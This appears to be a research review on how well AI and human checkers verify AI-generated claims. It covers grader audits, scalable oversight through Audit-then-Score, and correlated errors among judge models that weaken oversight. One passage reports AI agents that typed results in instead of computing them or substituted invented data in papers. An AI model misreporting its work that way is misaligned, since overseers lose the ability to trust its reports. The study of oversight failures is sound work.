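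DeVerna and colleagues also gave the models summaries of PolitiFact articles, and GPT-4o's score rose to 0.90. The system that wrote the summaries had seen PolitiFact's verdicts, and each summary came with the verdict included. For 98% of claims, the right article was among the top six results. The researchers take the higher score as evidence that models can reach the right label when they have good information, but the test mainly shows that models can find a fact-check and repeat it. That is useful for viral rumours but doesn't test the models' own judgement.

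Professional fact-checkers also rate an unusually small share of claims as true. Wack and Warren cite a count in which only 11% of PolitiFact's verdicts, and 29% of those from the fact-checking site Snopes, were true or mostly true. Zhao and colleagues, by contrast, found that more than 90% of the claims in biographies written by GPT-4o were supported. A model that tends to answer "false" could do well on PolitiFact's claims but wrongly flag many claims in an ordinary AI answer.

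### How OpenAI tested its grader

AI developers use claim checkers to report how often their own models make things up. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a grading model with web access that extracts claims from answers to typical ChatGPT questions and looks for major and minor errors. By this measure, GPT-5's reasoning model had a 65% smaller share of claims with errors than its predecessor, o3.

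To validate the grader, OpenAI had people independently assess claims that the grader had extracted, and they agreed with it 75% of the time. The card gives no sample size and no kappa, so it is unclear how far 75% exceeds the agreement expected by chance. Kappa would be 0.50 if the people and the grader each called half the claims true, but 0.04, barely better than chance, if the people called 90% true and the grader 80%.

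OpenAI also inspected the disagreements and found that the grader tended to be better than the people at identifying errors. This is plausible, since a person in a hurry may accept a claim that a longer search would disprove. Amatya and colleagues found the opposite with VeriScore, whose rejections were often wrong. Both results could be right, because the graders, evidence and claims differed. But OpenAI inspected only disagreements, so it couldn't have found false claims that the grader and the people had both accepted.

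A noisy grader can still show which of two models is more accurate, provided its error rates are the same for both. If it wrongly flags the same share of true claims from each model, the measured improvement is smaller than the real one. If the newer model's mistakes are more convincing, the grader may miss more of them, which would make the improvement look larger than it is. Publishing the grader's miss and false-alarm rates for each model would help show whether the measured improvement is too small or too large.

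### Reading a disagreement

When a checker and a person disagree, the checker may be wrong, the person may be wrong, or the claim may have no clear answer. Zhao and colleagues looked at 50 claims on which their students had disagreed with each other:

| Cause | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| How strictly to judge | 35% | Ramesses III "established the stability of Egypt". He defended it against enemies, but its economy was under strain. |
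| Subjective or vague wording | 26% | An actor "has showcased his appeal in the fashion industry". He had modelled at a fashion event. |
| A student's mistake | 24% | Antonio Gasalla has received a Konex Award. This is true, but finding it takes a targeted search. |
| More than one reading | 15% | *City of Men* is a TV series. There is also a film with that name. |

In about three quarters of these cases, no student had made a clear mistake. Counting such claims against a checker makes it look worse than it is. Leaving them out, as in the consensus row of the VeriScore audit, means the result applies only to clear claims. An audit can report both figures, along with the number of disputed claims.

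An auditor can sort the disagreements by giving a third person the claim and all the evidence either side found, without revealing which verdict came from the checker. The third person then decides whether the checker was wrong, the first person was wrong, or the claim was too vague to judge. Cases like the Konex Award are quick to resolve because anyone can read the right page once someone has found it. The third person should also review some claims on which the checker and the first person agreed, in case both accepted the same plausible falsehood.

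A model and a human fact-checker can also reach the same verdict for different reasons. *Beyond Verdicts* (2026) compares language models' reasoning with that of human experts on claims about scientific studies. In one example, both the experts and the model objected that a claim generalised too hastily, but the model also objected that it left out relevant evidence. Many of the model arguments that differed from the experts' reasoning were valid, so a mismatch is a reason to examine an argument but isn't enough to reject it.

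### How many claims to audit

If an auditor labels n randomly chosen claims and the checker agrees on a share p of them, the 95% margin of error is approximately

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

With 300 claims and 84% agreement, the 95% margin of error is about 4 percentage points either way. Halving the margin takes roughly four times as many claims, so a margin of 2 points would require about 1,300.

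The margin of error depends on the number of claims behind each figure. The 84% for VeriScore is based on 203 consensus claims, so its margin is about 5 points. The 65% for rejected claims is based on only about 80 claims, so the true figure could be between about 55% and 75%.

Random samples are a poor way to measure how often a checker misses false claims when the generator is accurate. If 5% of claims are false, a random sample of 300 contains only about 15 false ones. A checker that misses 3 of those 15 has a measured miss rate of 20%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 4% to 48%.

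Amatya and colleagues sampled accepted and rejected claims separately, which gives enough of each to judge both kinds of verdict. To estimate overall accuracy, the auditor then has to weight the results by how common each verdict is. Suppose a checker accepts 90% of all claims, and is right on 97% of its acceptances and 65% of its rejections. Its overall accuracy is 0.9 × 0.97 + 0.1 × 0.65, or about 94%. Without weighting, a sample with equal numbers of each would give 81%.

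The most useful figure for an overseer who plans to let accepted claims through unread is the share of them that are false. If an auditor examines 300 randomly chosen accepted claims and finds none that are false, that share is probably below 1%. The 1% limit comes from dividing 3 by the number of claims examined, a rule that works only when the auditor finds no errors.

These calculations assume that the claims are independent, but a checker's mistakes can cluster within an answer. Zhao and colleagues' 786 claims came from 18 biographies, about 44 from each, so two or three biographies could account for much of the 38-claim difference between BAFE and SAFE. Taking one claim from each of 300 answers gives more information than taking 300 claims from seven answers.

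Labelling for the BAFE comparison took about 10 hours. At that pace, one person could label 300 biography claims in about four hours, so repeating the audit is practical whenever the generator or the source of evidence changes.

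## Claims that experts struggle to check

A student can check a biography in an hour or two because most of its claims need only the right web page. Research agents, which are AI systems that read many sources and write long reports with citations, make claims that are much harder to check. *DeepFact*, by Huang and colleagues, describes a report that said 75% of American participants in a 2024 trial called PILLAR preferred an injected HIV-prevention drug to daily pills. The trial was not due to finish until December 2025, and the press release cited in the report did not mention it. A quick search could easily miss the error, because other studies had found similar preferences.

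### Testing specialists with known-answer claims

To test how well people check such reports, Huang and colleagues recruited doctoral students who had published as first author in the field they would check, such as public health or control theory. Each student wrote six research questions, had AI research agents answer them, and picked the three reports they felt most confident about checking. The test set has 15 reports, which implies that only five students took part.

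The students judged about 40 sentences from each report. The selection favoured sentences central to the report's argument and those that an automatic checker flagged as doubtful. A sentence counted as supported only if every part of it was.

Hidden among the 621 sentences were 143 known-answer claims. The researchers made 120 of these by putting an error into a real sentence from a report, so they knew the result was false without having to research the subject themselves. The errors imitate mistakes that research agents make:

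| Original sentence | Altered sentence |
|---|---|
| Credits one finding to Guo and another to Forsberg | Swaps the two names |
| About one soil bacterium in 1,000 carries a resistance gene | One in 300 does |
| Persistence was among the factors linked to better listening scores | Persistence was the primary factor |

The other 23 were true sentences that each made a narrow claim and cited a source for it. A language model and then a person had compared each one with its source. When the students later saw how all 143 claims had been made, they agreed with 99.3% of the intended answers.

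The specialists' 60.8% accuracy comes from this test, in which the students, working alone, judged 87 of the 143 claims correctly. Only 23 of the claims were true, so at least 33 of the students' 56 mistakes were on false claims. They therefore accepted at least 28% of the 120 false claims, or 47% if they judged every true claim correctly.

Someone who rejected every claim would have scored 84% on this test. The same approach would work poorly on a real report, because 73% of the ordinary sentences in the test set were supported. The test included only 23 true claims, so it provides little evidence of how often specialists reject true statements.

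Carelessness is an unlikely explanation, because the students earned about $30 an hour and knew that full payment depended on passing a hidden test. In a pilot study, the researchers had seen people tire over long reports and struggle with subjects only slightly outside their own. Adding a second person often raised agreement without improving accuracy, because that person tended to defer to the first.

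### Audit-then-Score

If researchers score a checker against labels like these, it loses a point whenever it correctly rejects a claim that the specialist wrongly accepted. Huang and colleagues therefore let checkers dispute the labels, in a procedure they call Audit-then-Score:

1. Specialists label the claims and briefly explain their verdicts.
2. A checker judges the same claims. Where it disagrees with a label, it submits its own verdict with evidence.
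3. An auditor, here the specialist, compares the two explanations and changes the label if the checker's case is stronger.
4. The accepted changes produce a new version of the labels, and the researchers score the checker against it.

The researchers ran this three times after the first labelling, each time with a stronger checker. SmolAgents is a general-purpose agent, and DeepFact-Eval is their own checker.

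| Round | Checker | Labels correct on known-answer claims | Claims needing a specialist's attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| First labelling | None | 60.8% | 621 |
| Audit 1 | SmolAgents with GPT-4.1 | 80.4% | 361 |
| Audit 2 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 | 86% | 247 |
| Audit 3 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 90.9% | 182 |

The three audits together took about half as much of the specialists' time as the first labelling.

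The published percentages show what happened to each of the 143 claims in the first audit:

| Specialist's first verdict | Checker's verdict | Specialist right after the audit | Specialist wrong after the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 64 | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | 19 | 4 |
| Wrong | Right | 32 | 8 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 16 |

The specialists judged 87 claims correctly alone, the checker judged 104, and the two together judged 115. The specialists accepted most of the checker's good corrections and rejected most of its bad ones, although it led them to abandon four correct verdicts. This is evidence for scalable oversight in its stronger sense, because people who often misjudged the claims on their own could usually tell which side of a dispute had better evidence.

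The specialists corrected none of the 16 claims that both sides had got wrong. Audit-then-Score finds errors through disagreement, so an error that the specialist and the checker share remains until a better checker disputes it. When AI agents did the auditing, it made little difference whether the stronger agent audited the weaker one or the reverse. Huang and colleagues conclude that the available evidence limits an audit more than the auditor's judgement does.

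Some of the improvement may have come simply from looking at a claim again. No group of specialists rechecked the claims without a checker's help, so the experiment can't separate the effect of a second look from the effect of the checker.

An overseer can save time by auditing only some of the disputes. In a simulation based on the same data, auditing a random three quarters of them in each round gave 89.5% accuracy after three rounds, and auditing half gave 85.3%.

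### Checkers that reject too much or accept too much

Huang and colleagues scored several checkers on all 621 sentences, using the final labels and counting both contradicted and unsettled claims as unsupported. The last two columns are calculated from the published accuracy, precision and recall. Each checker ran on GPT-4.1 unless otherwise noted.

| Checker | Accuracy | Supported sentences rejected | Unsupported sentences accepted |
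|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | 52.5% | 63% | 23% |
| SAFE | 55.9% | 59% | 20% |
| FIRE | 58.5% | 42% | 41% |
| GPT-Researcher | 69.1% | 1% | 78% |
| DeepFact-Eval | 83.4% | 12% | 24% |
| DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 87.2% | 8% | 20% |

About 60% of the sentences were supported, so accepting every sentence would have scored higher than the first three checkers. VeriScore and SAFE rejected most of the supported sentences. These checkers label a claim unsupported when no search snippet confirms it, even if the full text of a paper would support it.

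The scoring rule added to these checkers' false alarms because they judge small claims, and the comparison rejected a whole sentence if any of its claims failed. A checker that wrongly rejects 10% of true claims would, on average, reject 34% of true sentences with four claims each.

GPT-Researcher, the most accurate of the general research agents, had the opposite problem and accepted nearly four fifths of the unsupported sentences. It reads widely and almost always finds something on the right subject, but it tends to treat related material as support. A larger search budget raised the cost by more than half without improving its accuracy.

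DeepFact-Eval also reads widely, but it looks for the details that decide the question. It first reads the whole report to work out what the sentence being checked means in context. It then writes up to five search queries, collects documents and has a smaller model summarise them. Next, it goes back to each document with specific questions about anything important the summary left out. If the evidence is still insufficient, it runs a second round of searches before giving its verdict and reasons.

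DeepFact-Eval improves on SAFE almost entirely by raising fewer false alarms. With GPT-5, it rejected 8% of supported sentences, compared with 59% for SAFE, but both checkers accepted about a fifth of the unsupported ones. An overseer who uses DeepFact-Eval will waste far less time on true claims but will still miss many errors.

Some of DeepFact-Eval's misses involved a small error inside a mostly correct sentence. One sentence listed several sets of "multi-hop" questions, which require combining several facts. DeepFact-Eval confirmed the rest of the sentence but overlooked that one of the sets, Natural Questions, consists mostly of questions that need only one fact. It also accepted a claim that earlier researchers had trained a special model to grade long texts. They had used existing models, but the cited paper contained the same error.

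A claim can match its citation and still be wrong. According to the survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), no current benchmark tests every step from the claim to the citation, the cited passage and the reliability of the source.

### The cost of a careful check

DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 costs $1.16 per sentence because it processes about half a million tokens for each one. Checking related sentences in groups of ten, with shared evidence, reduces this to $0.21 per sentence. Checking 300 sentences in a report would cost $348 one at a time or $63 in groups.

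Grouping lowers accuracy from 83.4% to 76.3%, which Huang and colleagues describe as a minor loss. But the same figures imply that the checker accepts about 44% of unsupported sentences, up from 24%. Grouping may be good enough for estimating a report's overall accuracy, but it is a bad way to save money when the purpose is to catch errors.

Human experts cost much more. Building the full set of 944 labelled sentences, including a separate set on computer science, took over 400 hours of expert time. That is about 25 minutes per sentence, or roughly $13 at the students' average rate of pay.

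### Labels that the checker helped to set

DeepFact-Eval's score may be biased in its favor. The second and third audits used versions of it to challenge labels, and a specialist adopted some of the final labels because of those challenges. The audits did not use SAFE, VeriScore or GPT-Researcher in this way.

Bias in the final labels could account for all of DeepFact-Eval's 14-point lead over GPT-Researcher, but this is unlikely. These labels were still wrong on 9% of the known-answer claims, and at that rate about 57 of the 621 sentences would be mislabelled. Correcting a label that favoured DeepFact-Eval over GPT-Researcher would lower one score and raise the other, so about 45 such errors would be enough to erase the lead. Nearly all the errors would therefore have to favour DeepFact-Eval. Erasing its lead over SAFE would take about 85 wrong labels, more than the estimated total.

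The known-answer claims provide a fairer comparison because no checker could change their answers. Huang and colleagues report that none of the rival checkers beat DeepFact-Eval on these claims. DeepFact-Eval is probably the best of these checkers, though its lead over the research agents may be smaller than it appears in the table.

The researchers also tested DeepFact-Eval on three older datasets whose labels it had not influenced. On SciFact, it agreed with 84.6% of the labels. Experts reviewed the disagreements and found that some labels didn't match their own evidence, which raised DeepFact-Eval's estimated accuracy to 94.7%. On ExpertQA, it disagreed with 90 of 200 labels. Experts re-examined 30 of the disputed claims without seeing either verdict, and agreed with DeepFact-Eval on 28.

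Like OpenAI's inspection of its grader, these reviews covered only disagreements, so they could raise DeepFact-Eval's score but not lower it. The researchers didn't run the rival checkers on these datasets, so the results don't show which checker is best.

*Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* (Ai, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides independent evidence that shallow searches lead to too many rejections. The study used 718 claims from five databases that scientists maintain, with labels based on the curators' decisions. On 406 claims about molecular biology, Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed with the databases 60.3% of the time when it read one abstract chosen by experts, and 52.2% when it read five abstracts from a search. In both cases, it rejected too many claims because it treated a lack of support as evidence against them.

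Agents that could keep searching did better on the same biology claims, where the coding agents Claude Code and Codex agreed with the databases between 74% and 86% of the time. On claims about atomic nuclei, they agreed only about a fifth of the time, mostly because they answered "uncertain". ProClaim, a system that Ai and colleagues built, agreed 52% of the time on those claims. It records each relevant fact in a separate file, along with its source and whether it supports the claim, and uses this record to decide what to search for next and when to stop.

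### What a search cannot settle

All these tests use claims that published sources can settle. Huang and colleagues told their students to avoid questions that called for predictions, opinions or new experiments. DeepFact-Eval's 87.2% therefore doesn't apply to several kinds of claim that an AI system might make:

| Kind of claim | Example | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| New finding | This ore contains an unknown element. | Repeating the experiment |
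| Forecast | Demand for radium will double within ten years. | Waiting ten years |
| Value judgement | Curie's second prize was more deserved than her first. | No document, although one may give reasons |
| Step of reasoning | Curie won the 1911 prize alone, so she did the research alone. | Testing whether the conclusion follows |
| An agent's report of its own work | I ran the analysis on every payment in the file. | The code, the data and the logs |

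In June 1898, no published source could have confirmed that the ore pitchblende contained an unknown element. Marie and Pierre Curie announced the element, polonium, the next month. A checker that treats missing support as an error would reject a new finding like this because it is new. A checker that can label claims "not settled" could only pass the finding to someone able to repeat the work.

A checker can sometimes test a factual claim related to a forecast or value judgement. For example, it can confirm that an agency published a forecast, but this doesn't show that the forecast is right. In the DeepFact tests, a specialist checked one report's claim that reinforcement learning was "the most promising approach" to scheduling projects under uncertainty. The specialist searched recent reviews for signs that the field agreed, found none, and marked the claim inconclusive. This search could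 test for a consensus, but not whether the method was in fact the most promising.

A step of reasoning can reach a wrong conclusion from facts that are all easy to confirm. For example, the Nobel website shows that Curie received the whole 1911 prize, but that doesn't mean she did the research without her husband. Besides retrieving evidence for each fact, the verifier has to judge for itself whether the conclusion follows.

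Finding what a report leaves out takes a separate measure of recall. *DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compared reports from 16 research agents with lists of relevant facts drawn from Wikipedia. The best agent scored 57% on a measure that combines how many directions a report covers and how far it follows each one.

An agent's account of its own work is a particular problem for oversight, because the agent may be the only source. *Beyond the Text* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how a paper written by an AI agent can differ from the experiment behind it. The agent may have typed the results into the program instead of computing them, left out the method the paper describes, or replaced a real dataset with invented data.

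The checker ReAgent extracts a paper's claims, looks for the matching code and then reruns the experiments. It needs both the code check and the rerun because reading the code can't show that it produced the reported numbers, and a rerun can reproduce the numbers with a method that differs from the paper's. ReAgent is allowed to fix small problems, such as a wrong file path, but not to change the method.

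This kind of check works only if the evidence still exists. Shen and colleagues considered 188 agent-written projects and could audit 96 of them. Most of the others lacked a dataset or a trained model that the experiment needed.

### Checking an analysis against its computation

An agent can instead record its evidence while it works. Jin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *VeriGraph*, trained a small model to analyse data by writing code and to build its answer with three commands:

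- *bind* turns a computed value into a claim. The agent writes a sentence with a gap, and the program fills the gap with the value of an existing variable. It rejects sentences that have no gap.
- *infer* adds a conclusion, together with the earlier claims it depends on and the reasoning.
- *submit_answer* marks the final claims. The program then keeps the chain of claims behind them, and the saved code shows how each value was computed.

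In one example, a user asks which of three warehouses to restock first:

| Warehouse | Stock | Daily demand | Days until a delivery could arrive | Days until stock runs out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 120 | 30 | 6 | 4 |
| B | 200 | 20 | 4 | 10 |
| C | 90 | 15 | 3 | 6 |

The agent computes the last column by dividing stock by daily demand and subtracting the delivery time. The result for Warehouse A is −2 days, so it will run out two days before a delivery could arrive, while B and C have days to spare. The agent uses *bind* to state these results and *infer* to conclude that A should come first.

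A checker can verify the numbers by running the code again, although no website could confirm that conclusion. If the answer is wrong, a reviewer can trace the mistake to the table, the calculation, the wording of a claim or the final inference.

Jin and colleagues measured the share of claims in an agent's answers that had enough support in the agent's own record. The share was 87.6% for VeriGraph and 59.5% for an agent that used the same base model but kept an ordinary log. The best agent with an ordinary log, which ran on GPT-5.4, reached 78.5%.

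The measure favours VeriGraph because it compares the answer with the recorded claims the answer was built from. It also doesn't show whether an answer is right. One version of VeriGraph, trained only on short examples of single steps, scored 95% for support but answered 6% of questions about tables correctly.

Jin and colleagues acknowledge that the record also can't guarantee that a claim describes its number correctly. In one of their examples, a report on card payments, the agent states that processing fees range from 10% to 99% of a transaction, with an average of 54.3%. The claim is fully traceable because the numbers come from the fee file. But merchants don't pay half of each sale in card fees, and the file probably lists the rates in hundredths of a percent.

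## Errors that the checker shares with the generator

Suppose 10 claims in 100 are false, and five of those are misconceptions shared by the generator and the checker. If the checker catches 90% of the other errors but only 20% of the shared ones, it misses on average 0.5 ordinary errors and 4 shared ones, or 4.5 false claims in total. A developer who had tested the checker only on random errors, such as altered dates, would have measured a 90% catch rate and expected it to miss one.

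Adding a second checker with the same misconceptions makes little difference. If its other mistakes are independent, it cuts the undetected ordinary errors from 0.5 to 0.05, but both checkers still miss the four misconceptions.

### How alike models' mistakes are

Two accurate models agree on most claims because both are usually right. A measure called error consistency corrects for this in the same way as Cohen's kappa, but it compares whether the models are right or wrong instead of which labels they give. If two models with accuracies a₁ and a₂ made independent errors, they would both be right or both be wrong on a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) of the claims, which is the agreement expected by chance. Two models that are each right on 90 of 100 claims would be expected to agree on 82 and share one error. If they share five errors, they agree on 90 claims, and their error consistency is (0.90 −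 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44.

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) extended this measure to multiple-choice questions. Their version, Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA), also accounts for whether two models favour the same wrong option and how much probability each gives it. They had nine judge models mark other models' free-text answers to hard exam questions without outside information. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after adjusting for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct but only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%). They also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable.

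Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models give the same answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. Among 71 models on Stanford's Helm leaderboard, pairs gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. Among 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% at random.

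Choosing models from different developers removes only part of this agreement. On Helm, having the same developer raised the rate at which two models agreed on their errors by about 2 percentage points, while two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13 points more often than an average pair. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, a shared developer added about 7 points, a shared base architecture about 8, and high accuracy about 5.

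These figures may overstate shared misconceptions. The random baseline assumes that all the wrong options are equally likely to be chosen, and the answer key may be wrong. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 and three Claude models all missed 6 of 46 hard science questions. On one, the key was B and every model answered D. That could be a shared misconception or a mistake in the key, and someone would have to work through the question to tell which.

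### How many judges a panel is worth

Developers often ask several models to judge the same item and trust the result more if they agree. If n judges have an average error correlation of r, the effective number of independent judges is

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports an average correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, made from five small open models with two prompts each. The ten are therefore equivalent to 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21), or about 3.5, independent judges. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could not raise this number above 1 / 0.21, or about 4.8.

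The three newest models in the study were more accurate but less independent. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from different developers, and each was right on 91% to 93% of the items. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which made the three equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges, and they all made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Across all the frontier models tested, pairs from different developers had about the same error correlation (0.42) as pairs from the same developer (0.40).

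Pairing a frontier model with a small open one gave a correlation of only 0.07. This is partly because their error rates differ. If one judge is wrong 11% of the time and another 34%, the correlation between their errors can't exceed about 0.49, even if the weaker judge repeats every mistake the stronger one makes. More independence also didn't mean better verdicts. A mixed panel of eleven models was worth 3.8 independent judges and its majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, while the GPT, Claude and Grok panel reached 93.3%. The formula measures how much independent information the votes contain, and Hossain and colleagues warn that it doesn't predict majority-vote accuracy.

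*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) reports that the errors of nine models from seven families had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the panel equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never be unanimously wrong. The panel was right on 72.0% of items, and its best member alone was right on 71.8%. More sophisticated ways of weighting the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to correlation.

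Models that work in different ways can still make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared ordinary language models with Jev, a model that returns only probabilities for a fixed set of answers. On the items where Jev was most confident and wrong, 96.0% of the language models' verdicts matched its answer, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. Some of this agreement may come from the models understanding the rating scale differently than people do, since most of the models gave lower ratings than people did.

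None of these studies tested the whole job of a claim checker:

| Study | What the models did | What they could consult |
|---|---|---|
| Goel and colleagues | Marked answers to exam questions | Their own knowledge |
| Kim and colleagues | Answered multiple-choice questions and rated résumés | Their own knowledge, or the résumé and job description |
| Hossain and colleagues | Chose the better of two responses | The two responses |
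| Kohli | Mostly decided how one sentence bears on another | The two sentences |
| Rao and Callison-Burch | Rated texts against a list of criteria | The text and the criteria |

Kohli's task is the closest to a verifier's, because a verifier also has to decide whether a claim follows from a passage. But the task didn't include finding the passage, and people disagree about many of the sentence pairs it used.

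### Measurements on fact-checking

*JuryProbe* (Zhou and Lin, 2026) is the most direct test of whether evidence reduces shared errors. Three small models from different developers judged short Wikipedia-based claims, first from memory and then with a trusted reference. A program created the false claims by changing a number or a name in true ones.

When judging from memory, the three models unanimously accepted 15.9% of the claims with altered numbers and 3.1% of those with altered names. Independent errors would have produced about 5% and 0.2%. With the references, the models never unanimously accepted a false claim of either type. These percentages cover only false claims that GPT-4o had been able to reject, so the errors were possible to spot.

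This test was easy because each reference directly contradicted the altered detail. Zhou and Lin also used 190 false claims from SciFact, the dataset of scientific claims, where the evidence had not been written to match the claim. The number of false claims that every model accepted fell from 10 to none, but the models still tended to miss the same claims. The correlation between their misses was 0.25 with selected sentences as evidence and 0.11 with the full abstract.

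Larger models shared more errors when they had no evidence. A panel of three models with 27 to 72 billion parameters unanimously accepted 21 of the 190 false claims, twice as many as the small panel. Zhou and Lin then gave the larger models the full abstracts for the claims that a majority of them had accepted. With the abstracts, a majority still accepted 2 of the 44 false claims in that group.

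Real searches are less reliable than trusted references. A simple keyword search found relevant evidence for only 30% to 44% of the false SciFact claims. Checking the small panel's accepted claims against this evidence cut the share of false claims accepted from 21% to about 2%, but it also cut the share of true claims accepted from 60% to about 30%. The checker avoided shared errors partly by rejecting claims it had found little evidence for.

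*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba et al., 2026) tests whether a more elaborate checker makes different mistakes from a simple one. In its "Tribunal", two model roles quote evidence for and against a claim, a third audits the quotations, and a program derives the verdict. In an early version, every role ran on the same 9-billion-parameter model as the single judge used for comparison. The Tribunal reached a verdict on 50 of 100 claims and was wrong on 22 of them. The single judge was wrong on the same 22 and on three more of the 50. The error consistency was 0.88, close to complete overlap.

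The researchers then gave both systems the same prepared evidence for 300 claims and replaced the auditor with a model from another developer. This made the Tribunal's verdicts neither more accurate nor more independent of the judge's. Every claim in these tests came from people, so the results show that two checkers share errors, but they don't show whether a checker shares errors with a generator.

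The best evidence on models checking their own output comes from medical images. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six models answer questions about scans and other images, then had every model judge every model's wrong answers without knowing which model had written them. All six accepted their own wrong answers more readily than the others', with odds 2.3 to 8.5 times as high after adjusting for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each generator's errors were. At those odds, a judge that accepts half of the other models' wrong answers would accept 70% to 90% of its own.

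Even with the proposed answer hidden, a model that answered the question again from scratch repeated the original error, or gave an answer compatible with it, in 79% of cases. The model had the image each time, so access to the evidence was not enough to prevent these errors.

### Does another developer's model help?

A checker from another developer avoids the extra leniency that a model shows towards its own errors, but it may still share many of the generator's misconceptions. It may also be better or worse at checking in general, which makes the effect of changing developers hard to isolate.

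Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, had models look for 150 planted errors in code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two reviews by the same Claude model found 42.7% of the errors, while one Claude review and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. The mixed pair did not find significantly more than two GPT-5.4 reviews, so the improvement may have come from GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer rather than from combining different models. A cheaper model from a third developer, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did no better than Claude reviewing its own work.

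A model can look biased towards its own answers when their errors are just hard to find. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), a study of mathematical proofs and answers, Gemini 2.5 Pro was worst at finding errors in its own responses. But GPT-5 was also worst at finding errors in Gemini's responses, which suggests that those errors were hard for any model to find.

### How a shared error survives retrieval

Retrieval gives a checker a chance to correct a misconception, but the same misconception can affect several of its steps.

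The checker may misread a sentence in the same way as the generator. In older British texts, "a billion" means a million million. If the generator reads it as a thousand million, a checker with the same habit will compare the claim with the original page and accept it. Kohli's nine judges were all wrong on 51 of 1,000 sentence pairs, but if their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one. In half of the 51 cases, the judges saw a contradiction that most people did not, so shared misreadings can cause false alarms as well as misses.

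In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) found that one checker made most of its mistakes after retrieval. When they limited the search to small collections built from known evidence, the model had all of the evidence for a claim in 56 of its 62 errors on claims with evidence. They also gave ten models from eight families identical passages for 215 claims that were known to be true or false. On 26 of those claims, at least seven models answered "not enough information". If each model had given that answer at its usual rate but on random claims, the expected number of claims with that much agreement would have been less than one. The researchers couldn't tell whether the models shared a weakness or the passages were inadequate.

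A neutral query leaves out the disputed part of a claim, but the query writer must first identify that part. Suppose the generator wrongly claims that Marie and Pierre Curie shared the 1911 Nobel Prize, and the query writer makes the same mistake. It might treat the subject of the prize as the doubtful part and search for "What did Marie and Pierre Curie win the 1911 Nobel Prize for?" A page stating that the prize was for chemistry would then seem to confirm the claim.

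**Trusting memory.** A verifier may rely on its memory even when the passage contradicts it. In the medical study, Jin and colleagues replaced each image with a similar one from another case. The models still accepted 66% of the wrong answers they had accepted before, and 70% of the right ones, so many of their verdicts did not depend on the details of the image. In the Tribunal study, Pavlíček and colleagues removed the relevant evidence and left only passages written for other claims. The systems still called 7% to 14% of claims true or false. Some of those passages may have been relevant by accident, but the systems could also have relied on memory.

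**Sources with the same error.** A verifier can read a passage correctly and still accept a false claim if the passage is wrong. In *FinVeriQA* (2026), researchers changed the figures in financial documents before a model used them to answer questions. The model's answers were then always wrong, but five attempts at the same question agreed about as often as before. A check against the same altered passage missed 65% of the wrong answers, compared with 23% for a check against evidence from an independent source.

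### Sources written by AI

AI-written pages can introduce shared errors even if the checker has no misconceptions of its own. If a generator invents a fact, someone publishes its text, and a later search returns that page, the checker will find support for the invention in the generator's own output. This could happen on a large scale, since the three models that Saeed and Razniewski tested wrote about 1.3 million encyclopedia articles from memory.

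Several such pages can agree without being independent, even if different models wrote them. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) studied model-written code that referred to software components that don't exist. Of the invented modules, 55% appeared in the output of more than one model, compared with 25% of the other inventions. The paper suggests that gaps in the training data lead models to similar confusions. If this also happens with facts, two AI-written pages could contain the same falsehood even if neither copied the other.

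A checker can reduce this risk by preferring the original record, such as the Nobel Prize website for a prize or a company's own filing for its revenue. For older facts, it can look for a page published before AI-written text became common. It can also trace pages to their sources and count pages with the same origin as one source. None of these measures removes the risk entirely, because original records contain errors too, and new subjects have no old pages.

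### How far evidence breaks the link

Good evidence can remove most shared errors when it directly settles the claim and the checker uses it. Zhou and Lin's results support this for short factual claims, although they tested checkers on altered claims, not on errors that a related generator had made on its own. When Min and colleagues gave ChatGPT Wikipedia passages, its estimates of its own factual precision also moved much closer to the human figure.

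In the opening example, the number of false claims that survive depends heavily on retrieval. Suppose that a passage settling the claim raises the catch rate on shared misconceptions from 20% to 90%, and that the checker finds such a passage 70% of the time. It then catches 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 20%, or 69%, of the misconceptions. About 2 false claims survive instead of 4.5, which is still twice as many as you would predict from a test on random errors.

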